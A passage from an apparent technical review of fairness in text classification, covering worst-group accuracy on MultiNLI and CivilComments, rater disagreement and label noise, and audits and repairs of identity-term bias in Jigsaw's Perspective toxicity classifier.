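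For LGBTQ people, this result is the opposite of Goyal and colleagues' average. Differences between the tasks could explain it. The posts in ModelCitizens came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities, and a language model had added an invented conversation around most of them. Suvarna and colleagues also asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react, while CivilComments raters judged whether a comment was toxic in general. With only three raters on each side, some disagreement is again due to chance. Agreement among raters was modest throughout, between 0.30 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

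Averages can also hide disagreement when its direction changes from one comment to the next. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, illustrate this with two simulated comments. Women agree that the first is toxic and men agree that it isn't, while the second comment reverses these ratings. Pooling the ratings of both comments hides the role of gender because women and men then look equally divided. The same effect could produce average odds close to 1 in Goyal and colleagues' data despite strong disagreement on individual comments.

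Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured each comment's polarization by the height of a second peak in its ratings relative to the main one. They tested whether splitting raters by a trait such as gender reduces polarization more than random splits of the same size. Across four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, gender and race consistently explained part of the polarization. In the two datasets with only five or six raters per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the raters were divided. They estimate that a reliable analysis needs up to 20 raters per comment, about twice as many as most CivilComments comments have.

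However, group membership only roughly predicts any one person's judgment. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that no single demographic variable or experience determines how people interpret toxic content. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides disagreement within a community, for instance over slurs that some members have reclaimed.

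Replacing human raters with language models doesn't avoid the problem. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every language model tested was more likely to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful than the study's statistical model predicted, and most were also more likely to do so for comments targeting Jewish people.

### Label noise and accuracy by group

Rater errors affect both the training data and the test score. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 comments about one group, 200 are toxic, and raters wrongly label 80 of the 800 harmless ones as toxic, so 280 comments carry the toxic label. A classifier that judged every comment correctly would match only 200 of those labels, for an accuracy of 71% in the group "toxic, mentions this group". A classifier that reproduced all the raters' errors would score 100%. Low accuracy in a group can therefore be partly due to wrong labels, and a rise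 in worst-group accuracy can come from copying the raters' mistakes.

Labels can be noisier for one group even if no rater is biased. If a share *p* of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, the chance that more than half of *n* randomly chosen raters do so is

$$P(\text{toxic label}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1 - p)^{n - k}$$

With ten raters, a comment that 10% of people find toxic almost never gets the toxic label, but a comment that 45% find toxic gets it about 26% of the time, even though most people don't find it toxic. A group whose comments are often borderline will have more of these accidental labels. No classifier can predict them from the text, so they lower the best accuracy any model can reach for that group.

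A model's ranking can also depend on whose ratings count as correct. Goyal and colleagues trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings and measured how often it scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On the Civil Comments test data, which general crowd workers labeled, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings did worst, at 86.9%, compared with 90.3% for the control pool's model and 91.4% for the African American pool's. On HateCheck, a separate set of test cases for hate speech detection, the LGBTQ pool's model did best, at 79.2%, compared with 74.6% and 70.9% for the other two.

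None of this measures how much of the gap between groups in CivilComments is noise. To estimate that, researchers would need many more ratings, from people inside and outside each group, for each test comment used to score models.

### Comments about a group and comments by its members

CivilComments groups comments by the identity they mention. A straight reader's opinion on same-sex marriage therefore belongs to the LGBTQ group, while a gay reader's complaint about parking fees does not. As a result, the benchmark can show whether a classifier penalises comments about a group, but not whether it penalises the way the group's members write.

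Misjudging comments that mention a group and misjudging comments written by its members are separate failures. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier findings that Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English, and that it was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. A comment in African American English that doesn't mention Black people falls outside the "Black" groups of CivilComments. Goyal and colleagues used identity mentions as a stand-in for both comments about a group and comments by its members, and they acknowledge that their sample mixes the two. A classifier could treat the words "Black" and "gay" fairly and still remove harmless comments because of the dialect or slang of the people who wrote them.

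## Accuracy by group in normally trained models

Standard training gives high average accuracy on both benchmarks but far lower accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues measured this on MultiNLI, and Koh and colleagues measured it on CivilComments.

| Benchmark | Model | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | BERT | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT | 92.2% | 56.0% |

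The two gaps have partly different causes. Errors on MultiNLI fit the pattern expected of a model that relies on negation words. On CivilComments, much of the gap arises because toxic comments are rare, whatever identity they mention.

### Training and test accuracy on MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT for 20 passes through the training pairs. It then classified 99.9% of them correctly, and also 99.9% of the training group where it did worst, which means one or two mistakes in 1,521 pairs. They also trained a version for only three passes, the usual length for BERT.

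| | After 3 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs, average | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Training pairs, worst group | 78.6% | 99.9% |
| Test pairs, average | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| Test pairs, worst group | 66.0% | 65.7% |

The extra 17 passes raised worst-group training accuracy by 21 points but didn't improve worst-group test accuracy. The network probably memorised the exceptions without learning to handle negation in new sentences. Training accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the problem. After 20 passes, test accuracy is 17 points lower than training accuracy on average and 34 points lower for the worst group.

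### Which MultiNLI group is worst

In their introduction, Sagawa and colleagues give "contradictory sentences with no negation words" as an example of a group on which a model that relies on the cue would fail. Later studies that name the worst group point to neutral pairs with negation instead:

- In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT's accuracy on this group was 62.1%. For RoBERTa, a model with the same basic design but more pretraining, it was 71.3%. The group had only 87 test pairs, so the standard error from sampling alone is about five points.
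- Chen and colleagues found 72.0% for BERT, with an average of 84.9%. They used almost twice as many training pairs as Sagawa and colleagues and a longer list of negation words, so the two worst-group figures aren't directly comparable.
- *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) reports results for ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model, on inference pairs with negation. Its accuracy was 75.1% on neutral pairs and 80.5% on entailments.

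In Sagawa and colleagues' own results, the worst group may have been entailment with negation. They report a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% for a tuned version of their standard model, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. That standard deviation fits a group of roughly 870 test pairs. Their split should contain about 910 entailments with negation, which is closer to 870 than the roughly 1,200 neutral pairs with negation. But they may have calculated the standard deviation from the size of the smallest group, whichever group was worst.

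Chen and colleagues list accuracies for all six groups, but only for models trained with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second time with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. JTT raised accuracy on neutral pairs with negation from 72.0% to 75.5% and lowered average accuracy to 83.0%, so accuracy probably differed more between groups under standard training.

| Label | Without negation | With negation |
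|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Entailment | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Neutral | 81.2% | 75.5% |

When negation is present, models are more accurate on contradictions and less accurate on entailment and neutral pairs, as expected of a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. Among pairs without negation, contradictions are no harder to classify than the others.

The counts in the training data explain why the presence of a negation word can affect predictions more than its absence. Contradictions make up a third of all pairs, but 76.1% of pairs with a listed negation word and 30.0% of pairs without one. If a model treated this cue as evidence independent of the rest of the pair, the presence of a listed word would multiply the odds of contradiction by about 6.4, while its absence would multiply them by about 0.86. For a neutral pair whose other words suggested a 20%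 chance of contradiction, a negation word would raise that chance to 61% and change the model's answer. For a contradiction whose other words suggested a 60% chance, the absence of negation would lower it only to 56%, leaving the answer unchanged.

Group size doesn't explain why accuracy is lower on neutral pairs with negation than on entailments with negation, which are even rarer in the training split. One possible reason is that an entailed hypothesis often restates part of the premise, which is evidence against contradiction, while neutral and contradictory hypotheses both tend to add something new. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the example of a neutral pair with the premise "that's not too bad" and the hypothesis "it's better than nothing". The negation word "nothing" is part of a fixed phrase here and doesn't deny the premise.

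The order can differ in other datasets. Chen and colleagues also trained BERT on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. BERT's accuracy was lowest, at 48.6%, on supported claims with negation, which correspond to entailment with negation.

### Standard training on CivilComments

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT for up to five passes through the CivilComments training data. Average accuracy hardly changed across their five training runs, but worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Worst-group accuracy was lower on the validation set (50.5%) than on the test set (56.0%). The validation set is a third the size of the test set, so its smallest groups contain fewer than 200 comments.

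The model failed mainly by missing toxic comments. It recognised only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions, and it was less accurate on toxic comments in general than on harmless ones. Its average accuracy of 92.2% barely reflects these errors, because so few comments are toxic. Only 8.0% of Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate on them. The share of toxic comments is probably somewhat higher in CivilComments-WILDS, because comments that mention an identity are more common there.

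The spurious cue would reduce these misses, because a mention of Jews or Hindus would make the model more likely to label a comment toxic. The low headline figure for standard training is therefore poor evidence that the model treats identity terms as signs of toxicity.

### Class balancing and the other baselines

Koh and colleagues then trained a class-balanced model by sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, without using any information about identities. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%.

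Class balancing works much like lowering the bar for calling a comment toxic. Let *p* be the chance that a comment is toxic given its text, and ρ the share of toxic comments in the original data. An ideal classifier trained on balanced data would give the comment these odds of being toxic:

$$\frac{p_{\text{balanced}}}{1 - p_{\text{balanced}}} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \cdot \frac{1 - \rho}{\rho}$$

If 8% of comments are toxic, the last factor is 11.5. The balanced classifier then flags any comment with more than an 8% chance of being toxic, whereas the original flags only those above 50%. A real network only approximates this, but the formula shows why a balanced classifier flags more comments, both toxic and harmless.

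Koh and colleagues also tried methods that use group labels. Some defined the groups by toxicity label alone, while others also used whether a comment mentions Black people, which gives four groups. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. CORAL and IRM add penalties meant to make a model work the same way across groups.

| Training method | Groups used in training | Average | Worst-group |
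|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Class balancing | label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group balancing | label and mention of Black people | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | label and mention of Black people | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | label and mention of Black people | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | label and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

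Class balancing alone reduces the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 36.2 points with standard training to 20.6 points, a drop of about 43%. Of the four methods that used mentions of Black people, the best beat class balancing by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs, and the other three did worse.

Koh and colleagues report that using these mentions slightly improved accuracy on comments about Black people but lowered it for some other groups, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people. They also ran group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of the label and the eight identities, which performed about the same as the other group DRO models. CORAL and IRM were both built on group balancing and did no better than it. Tuning had selected the weakest available penalties for both methods, so the penalties had little effect.

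### Accuracy by identity and label

Koh and colleagues published accuracies for all 16 groups, averaged over the models trained with group DRO on the label alone. Like class balancing, this method corrects for the rarity of toxic comments without using identities. The table below shows these accuracies and the share of toxic comments for each identity in the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
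|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

Accuracy on harmless comments varies widely by identity. The models wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments that mention Black people, but only 7.4% of those that mention Christians. Accuracy on harmless comments falls as the share of toxic comments among those mentioning an identity rises, with only "male" and "other religions" out of order. Accuracy on toxic comments tends to rise with that share. A model would produce this pattern if it scored comments as more likely to be toxic when they mention an identity with a high share of toxic comments.

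The same pattern could arise even if the model did not rely on identity terms. Discussions of race may contain more angry language or more borderline comments, and a model that responded only to those features would flag harmless comments about race more often.

The lowest accuracy in the table is still on toxic comments, at 69.2% for those that mention Christians. This nearly equals the models' average worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, so these comments must have been the worst group, or very close to it, in almost every run. A researcher who looked only at worst-group accuracy would learn little about how often the models wrongly flag non-toxic comments about Black people.

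Whether the models treat two identities equally also depends on the measure. The models are almost four times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it mentions Black people as if it mentions Christians. But their flags are more often correct for comments that mention Black people. The accuracies and group sizes imply that about 57% of the flagged comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 49% of those that mention Christians.

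### A word-count model with more false flags

In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) reports accuracies of 44.0% on harmless CivilComments-WILDS comments that mention Black people and 60.1% on those that mention Muslims. These are much lower than the 72.2% and 80.7% for Koh and colleagues' group DRO models.

Despite its recent date, Mansouri's result comes from a much simpler kind of model. It is a class-balanced logistic regression on up to 50,000 features, which are single words and two-word sequences. A method called TF-IDF gives each feature in a comment a value *x* that is higher if the feature is frequent in that comment and rare in others. The model then adds up these values, each multiplied by a learned weight *w*:

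$$\log \frac{p(\text{toxic})}{1 - p(\text{toxic})} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

If the word "black" has a positive weight, it raises the toxicity score of every comment that contains it. Two-word features such as "black people" capture a little context, but the model can't use the whole sentence as DistilBERT can. This probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also trained their models differently. The 44.0% therefore doesn't show that fine-tuned language models have become worse at the task.

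### Letting the model abstain

Moderation systems often send uncertain cases to people. In selective classification, a model gives an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. For a classifier with two labels, they defined confidence as

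$$\hat{c}(x) = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\hat{p}}{1 - \hat{p}}$$

where *p̂* is the probability the model gives its chosen label. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of examples the model answers.

Average accuracy rose on every dataset as coverage fell, but the worst group benefited less. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model abstained more. That experiment divided comments only by whether they mention Christianity, so it doesn't show how abstaining affects accuracy on comments that mention Black people or Muslims.

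Abstaining helps when wrong answers tend to be less confident than right ones. In the worst groups, Jones and colleagues found disproportionately many answers that were both confident and wrong. To describe this, they gave each answer a margin *m*, equal to its confidence if the answer is right and to minus its confidence if it is wrong. At threshold τ, the accuracy on answered examples is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \geq \tau)}{P(m \geq \tau) + P(m \leq -\tau)}$$

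"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, raising the confidence threshold for answering steadily improves accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%. For a group that the model usually gets wrong, more confident answers can therefore be less accurate. MultiNLI's worst group starts at 65% accuracy, and its slow improvement is consistent with this result.

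Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but abstains without regard to group. For example, if answering only half of all examples raises a model's average accuracy from 82% to 95%, the reference would raise the accuracy of a group that started at 65% to about 89%. The normally trained models did substantially worse than their references on the worst group. Group DRO models had more even accuracies from the start, and abstaining helped their worst group about as much as it did under the reference, with small gaps on two image datasets.

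A site that let a standard model decide high-confidence cases and sent the rest to moderators could therefore leave many of the worst group's errors uncorrected. Its average accuracy would still improve, which could hide the problem.

### Whether the word caused the error

Accuracy by group shows where a model makes errors, but it can't show whether the cue caused them. On MultiNLI, it also doesn't show which wrong label the model predicted. A neutral pair containing "never" counts as an error whether the model predicted "contradiction" or "entailment", although only "contradiction" is consistent with reliance on negation.

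Some apparent errors also come from wrong labels. Chen and colleagues give an example from MultiNLI. In the premise, Larry Gentilello says that no promising treatments exist so far. In the hypothesis, he asserts that effective treatments already exist, "not just treatments that hold promise". The dataset labels this pair "entailment", but the model correctly predicted "contradiction". Because "not" is on Chen and colleagues' list of negation words, the pair counts as an error on entailment with negation, just as if the negation had misled the model.

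Jones and colleagues found more such cases in two MultiNLI groups where their group DRO model became less accurate at very low coverage. Of the 20 examples from these groups on which the model was most confident, 17 had wrong labels.

Even with perfect labels, the groups would differ in topic and tone as well as in the cue. To find out whether the word "Black" caused a false flag, researchers have to change only that word and see whether the model's answer changes.

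## Tests of a deployed toxicity classifier with identity terms

Jigsaw and outside researchers have run this kind of test on Perspective, the service that gives other organisations access to Jigsaw's toxicity classifiers. A website sends Perspective a text, gets back a score between 0 and 1, and decides how high a score must be for the site to hide a comment or send it to a moderator. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

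The first warnings came from users. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reports that the tech site Engadget got a toxicity score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman" and a very low score for "I am a man". Before this, according to Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model had done well on its test data and Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy.

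### Identity terms in the training data

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the false alarms to the training data. Jigsaw's early models learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Dixon and colleagues compared these two rates for a list of 51 identity terms. Together with the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in their test set, the rates imply how often a comment with each term was toxic:

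$$p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{p(\text{term} \mid \text{toxic}) \; p(\text{toxic})}{p(\text{term})}$$

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share toxic among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
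| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The last column is approximate because the published rates are rounded, but it still shows a much stronger cue than in CivilComments. Most comments containing the word "gay" in the Wikipedia data were toxic, compared with 28% of comments that mention gay people in CivilComments.

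### Template sentences and the repair

To measure the effect on a model, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a slot for an identity term. Some templates are harmless with any term ("Gay people are just like everyone else"), and others are toxic ("Gay people are gross and universally terrible"). Filling the slots produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because sentences from one template differ only in the term, a model unaffected by the term would give them the same score.

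The repair was to add harmless text that contained the over-represented terms, until the toxic share for each term matched that of the whole dataset. If *T* of the *N* comments with a term are toxic and the overall toxic share is ρ, the number of harmless texts to add is

$$\frac{T}{\rho} - N$$

By the rates above, about 640 training comments contained "gay" and about 370 of those were toxic, so balancing this word alone required roughly 3,200 additional texts. Jigsaw added 4,620 texts for all terms together, taken from Wikipedia articles that it assumed were harmless. A check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless. Because toxic comments tend to be short, Dixon and colleagues balanced the terms separately within each range of comment lengths.

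They then trained the same kind of neural network on the original data alone, on that data plus the 4,620 chosen texts, and on that data plus 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. The random texts controlled for the effect of having more data. They trained each version ten times.

One of their measures was AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Another was how much the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the model flags, varied between terms:

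$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

The false negative version does the same for the share of toxic sentences that the model misses.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary test comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
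| With random texts | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With chosen texts | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The chosen texts reduced the variation in false positive rates by 29% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments, while the random texts didn't help. The differences for about 50 terms can't add up to 74, because each is at most 1, so the sums probably cover all ten runs. In that case, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11, so most of the gap remained.

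### Four kinds of score comparison

The equality differences depend on the score at which a site starts flagging comments, and Perspective's users choose that threshold themselves. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures that compare scores directly. They split the test data into comments that mention a given group and all other comments, which they call the background. They also separate toxic from harmless comments, and then compare random pairs:

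- **Subgroup AUC** is the chance that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless comment about the group. A low value means the model can't tell the two apart within the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false alarms.
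- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless background comment. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low, so the model will miss them.
- **Average equality gap (AEG)** compares comments with the same label. The negative AEG uses harmless comments and the positive AEG uses toxic ones.

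With *s* for a comment's score, the negative AEG is

$$\text{negative AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - P(s_{\text{background, harmless}} > s_{\text{group, harmless}})$$

It is 0.5 if harmless comments about the group always score higher than harmless background comments, −0.5 if they always score lower, and 0 if neither set tends to score higher.

An invented example with eight comments shows how the measures differ.

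| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Mentions gay people | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.95 |

Within the group, both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is 0.75 because in one of the four pairs, the toxic background comment at 0.6 scores below the harmless comment at 0.7. No single threshold can flag all the toxic comments without flagging a harmless one about gay people. The negative AEG is 0.5 because both harmless comments about gay people score higher than both harmless background comments.

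If the two harmless comments about gay people scored 0.35 and 0.55 instead, BPSN AUC would rise to 1 but the negative AEG would stay at 0.5. A threshold just below 0.6 would then classify everything correctly, although the model would still give these comments higher scores than other harmless comments. All of these measures can miss a difference in spread. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, none of them detected that a group's scores varied much more than the background's.

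A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on others. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained one BERT model on 360,975 comments from Civil Comments and another on the same number of comments that hardly mentioned identities. Their overall AUCs were almost the same (0.970 and 0.973). For comments about gay people, leaving out the identity comments raised BPSN AUC from 0.87 to 0.94, but lowered BNSP AUC from 0.97 to 0.93 and subgroup AUC from 0.86 to 0.82. The second model produced fewer false alarms partly because it gave low scores to comments about gay people even when they were toxic.

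### Perspective before and after the repair

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the repair. On the 77,000 template sentences, the results for seven of the terms were:

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Negative AEG, first model | Negative AEG, sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
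| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

With the first model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The sixth model scored the toxic sentence higher in 91% of such pairs. But the negative AEG for "gay" hardly changed. It was 0.47 for the sixth model, which means that a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group in about 97% of pairs. For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", the gap grew. The repair mostly lowered the scores of harmless sentences below those of toxic ones, but the model's scores still depended on the term.

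Results on real comments were weaker. The sixth model did better for most identities on comments under 100 characters. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. The results changed much less over comments of all lengths. In her slides *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman, a Jigsaw researcher, describes the two tests as showing "real improvement" on synthetic data and "mixed results" on real data.

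The difference fits how the repair worked. Jigsaw had added the most text at short lengths, where the imbalance was largest and the first model's bias was worst. Template sentences are short and use the same kind of identity terms that the repair targeted, so they probably overstate the benefit for comments in general. The comparison also lacks the control from Dixon and colleagues' experiment, so other changes between the first and sixth models may have contributed.

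### Names, disabilities and ordinary words

Later audits found similar effects for words outside Jigsaw's list. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures. They don't identify their toxicity model, but Hede and colleagues later wrote that it was Perspective. The highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. Of the comments that the model flagged with the pronoun, the name or both, 10% to 40% were flagged with only one, depending on the threshold.

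Some sensitivity to names is legitimate. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Hitler differs from comparing them to Gandhi. The difference between the toxicity scores for "I hate Justin Timberlake" (0.90) and "I hate Rihanna" (0.69) is harder to justify.

For disabilities, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, had Perspective score the sentence "I am a person" with and without an added description:

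| Added description | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "tall" | 0.03 |
| none | 0.08 |
| "blind" | 0.39 |
| "deaf" | 0.44 |
| "with mental illness" | 0.62 |

The classifier may score mentions of a disability as toxic partly because of the topics people discuss alongside it. In Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, comments about mental illness are unusually likely to contain words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs".

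Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, took 2,671 words from the transcripts of three American news programmes instead of starting from a list of identities. They put each word into five neutral templates, such as "We wrote … on the page" and "Did he say …?" For words like "gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women", Perspective still gave at least one sentence a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. Jigsaw had repaired Perspective for several of these words, so the improvement on Jigsaw's own templates didn't fully carry over to new ones.

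Another 325 inoffensive words never raised a sentence's score to 0.5 but had average scores clearly above those of a reference set of common words. They included "Black", "Catholic", "she", "toddler" and "Pakistan". A word needed an average score of only about 0.11 to qualify, compared with 0.09 for the reference words, and a site that hides only comments scoring above 0.5 could ignore such a difference.

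Perspective's sensitivity to particular words matters more to researchers who average its scores over many texts. Human raters found *PBS NewsHour* more civil than MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show*, with average incivility ratings of 3.9 and 5.0 out of 10. Perspective's average scores put them in the opposite order, at 0.17 for PBS and 0.15 for MSNBC. Hede and colleagues attribute this partly to PBS having more segments with words that raise the score, and partly to sarcasm on MSNBC that Perspective did not detect.

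### From template scores to error rates

A template test is a controlled experiment. If "I am a blind person" scores 0.39 and "I am a tall person" scores 0.03, replacing "tall" with "blind" must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

But a template score is not an error rate. Suppose a word adds δ to the score of every comment that contains it, and a site flags comments at threshold τ. The word then changes the decision only for comments that would otherwise have scored just below the threshold:

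$$\text{share of decisions changed} = P(\tau - \delta \leq s < \tau)$$

Here *s* is the score without the word's effect. The share depends on the scores of real comments, which templates don't provide. The effect δ also varies with the rest of the sentence. Hutchinson and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 sentences from Reddit with 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that disability organisations recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by 0.007 on average, and discouraged ones, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Some disabilities had larger effects, but both averages are far below the 0.31 increase from adding "blind" to "I am a person".

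Estimating the error rate requires real speech. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, collected 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mention an identity. They assumed that none were toxic, but Perspective flagged 10.3%, including "When bias drives discipline, black girls miss out on the chance to learn." Unlike a template score, this figure does not isolate the effect of the identity terms, because many of the tweets concern violence or discrimination and the paper reports no rate for tweets without such terms.

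### Perspective in 2025 and 2026

Jigsaw replaced Perspective's models over the years. *Something Just Like TRuST*, a 2025 paper on toxicity detection, still calls the service the state of the art. It describes the newer system as a multilingual BERT model that Jigsaw distilled into a smaller network for each language, and repeats the criticism that Perspective relies too much on surface patterns such as swear words.

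Recent evidence on identity terms is limited. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that Perspective often flags neutral or factual statements about groups as identity attacks. Its example is a sentence about the over-representation of Black people in arrest statistics, which has an identity-attack score of 0.51. The sentence comes from RealToxicityPrompts, which was published with Perspective scores in 2020, so the score may be from an older model. The example also has no matching sentence about another group, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "black".

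The date of a score matters because Jigsaw updated its models without version numbers that users could select. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later model. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49%. The audits from 2019 to 2021 therefore may not reflect how the current model behaves. Outsiders also can't tell why a bias persists, because Jigsaw hasn't documented in enough detail who labelled the training data or what instructions they followed.

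According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective service will end after December 31, 2026, because of lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Switching to another classifier doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities.

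Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare other classifiers with it on those texts after the shutdown. New template tests, however, require scores for new sentences, which will be unavailable unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

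## Training experiments that use group labels

Jigsaw repaired Perspective by adding harmless text that mentioned the affected groups. Researchers who can't collect new text can change how training uses the examples they already have. If they have group labels, they can make all groups count equally (group balancing), concentrate on the groups with the highest loss (group DRO), or train normally and then refit only the last layer on balanced data (Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR).

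### Group balancing

The largest MultiNLI group is 44 times the size of the smallest. Reweighting compensates by multiplying the loss of each example by a weight that depends on its group:

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m \, n_g}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *m* is the number of groups and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the size of group *g*. An entailment example with a listed negation word gets a weight of 22.6, and one without such a word gets 0.51.

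Resampling does not change the loss but draws examples from every group equally often. On average, it updates the network in the same direction as reweighting, but through many ordinary steps instead of a few very large ones. The third option is to discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest. For MultiNLI, this keeps 1,521 pairs per group, or 9,126 in total, and discards 96% of the training data.

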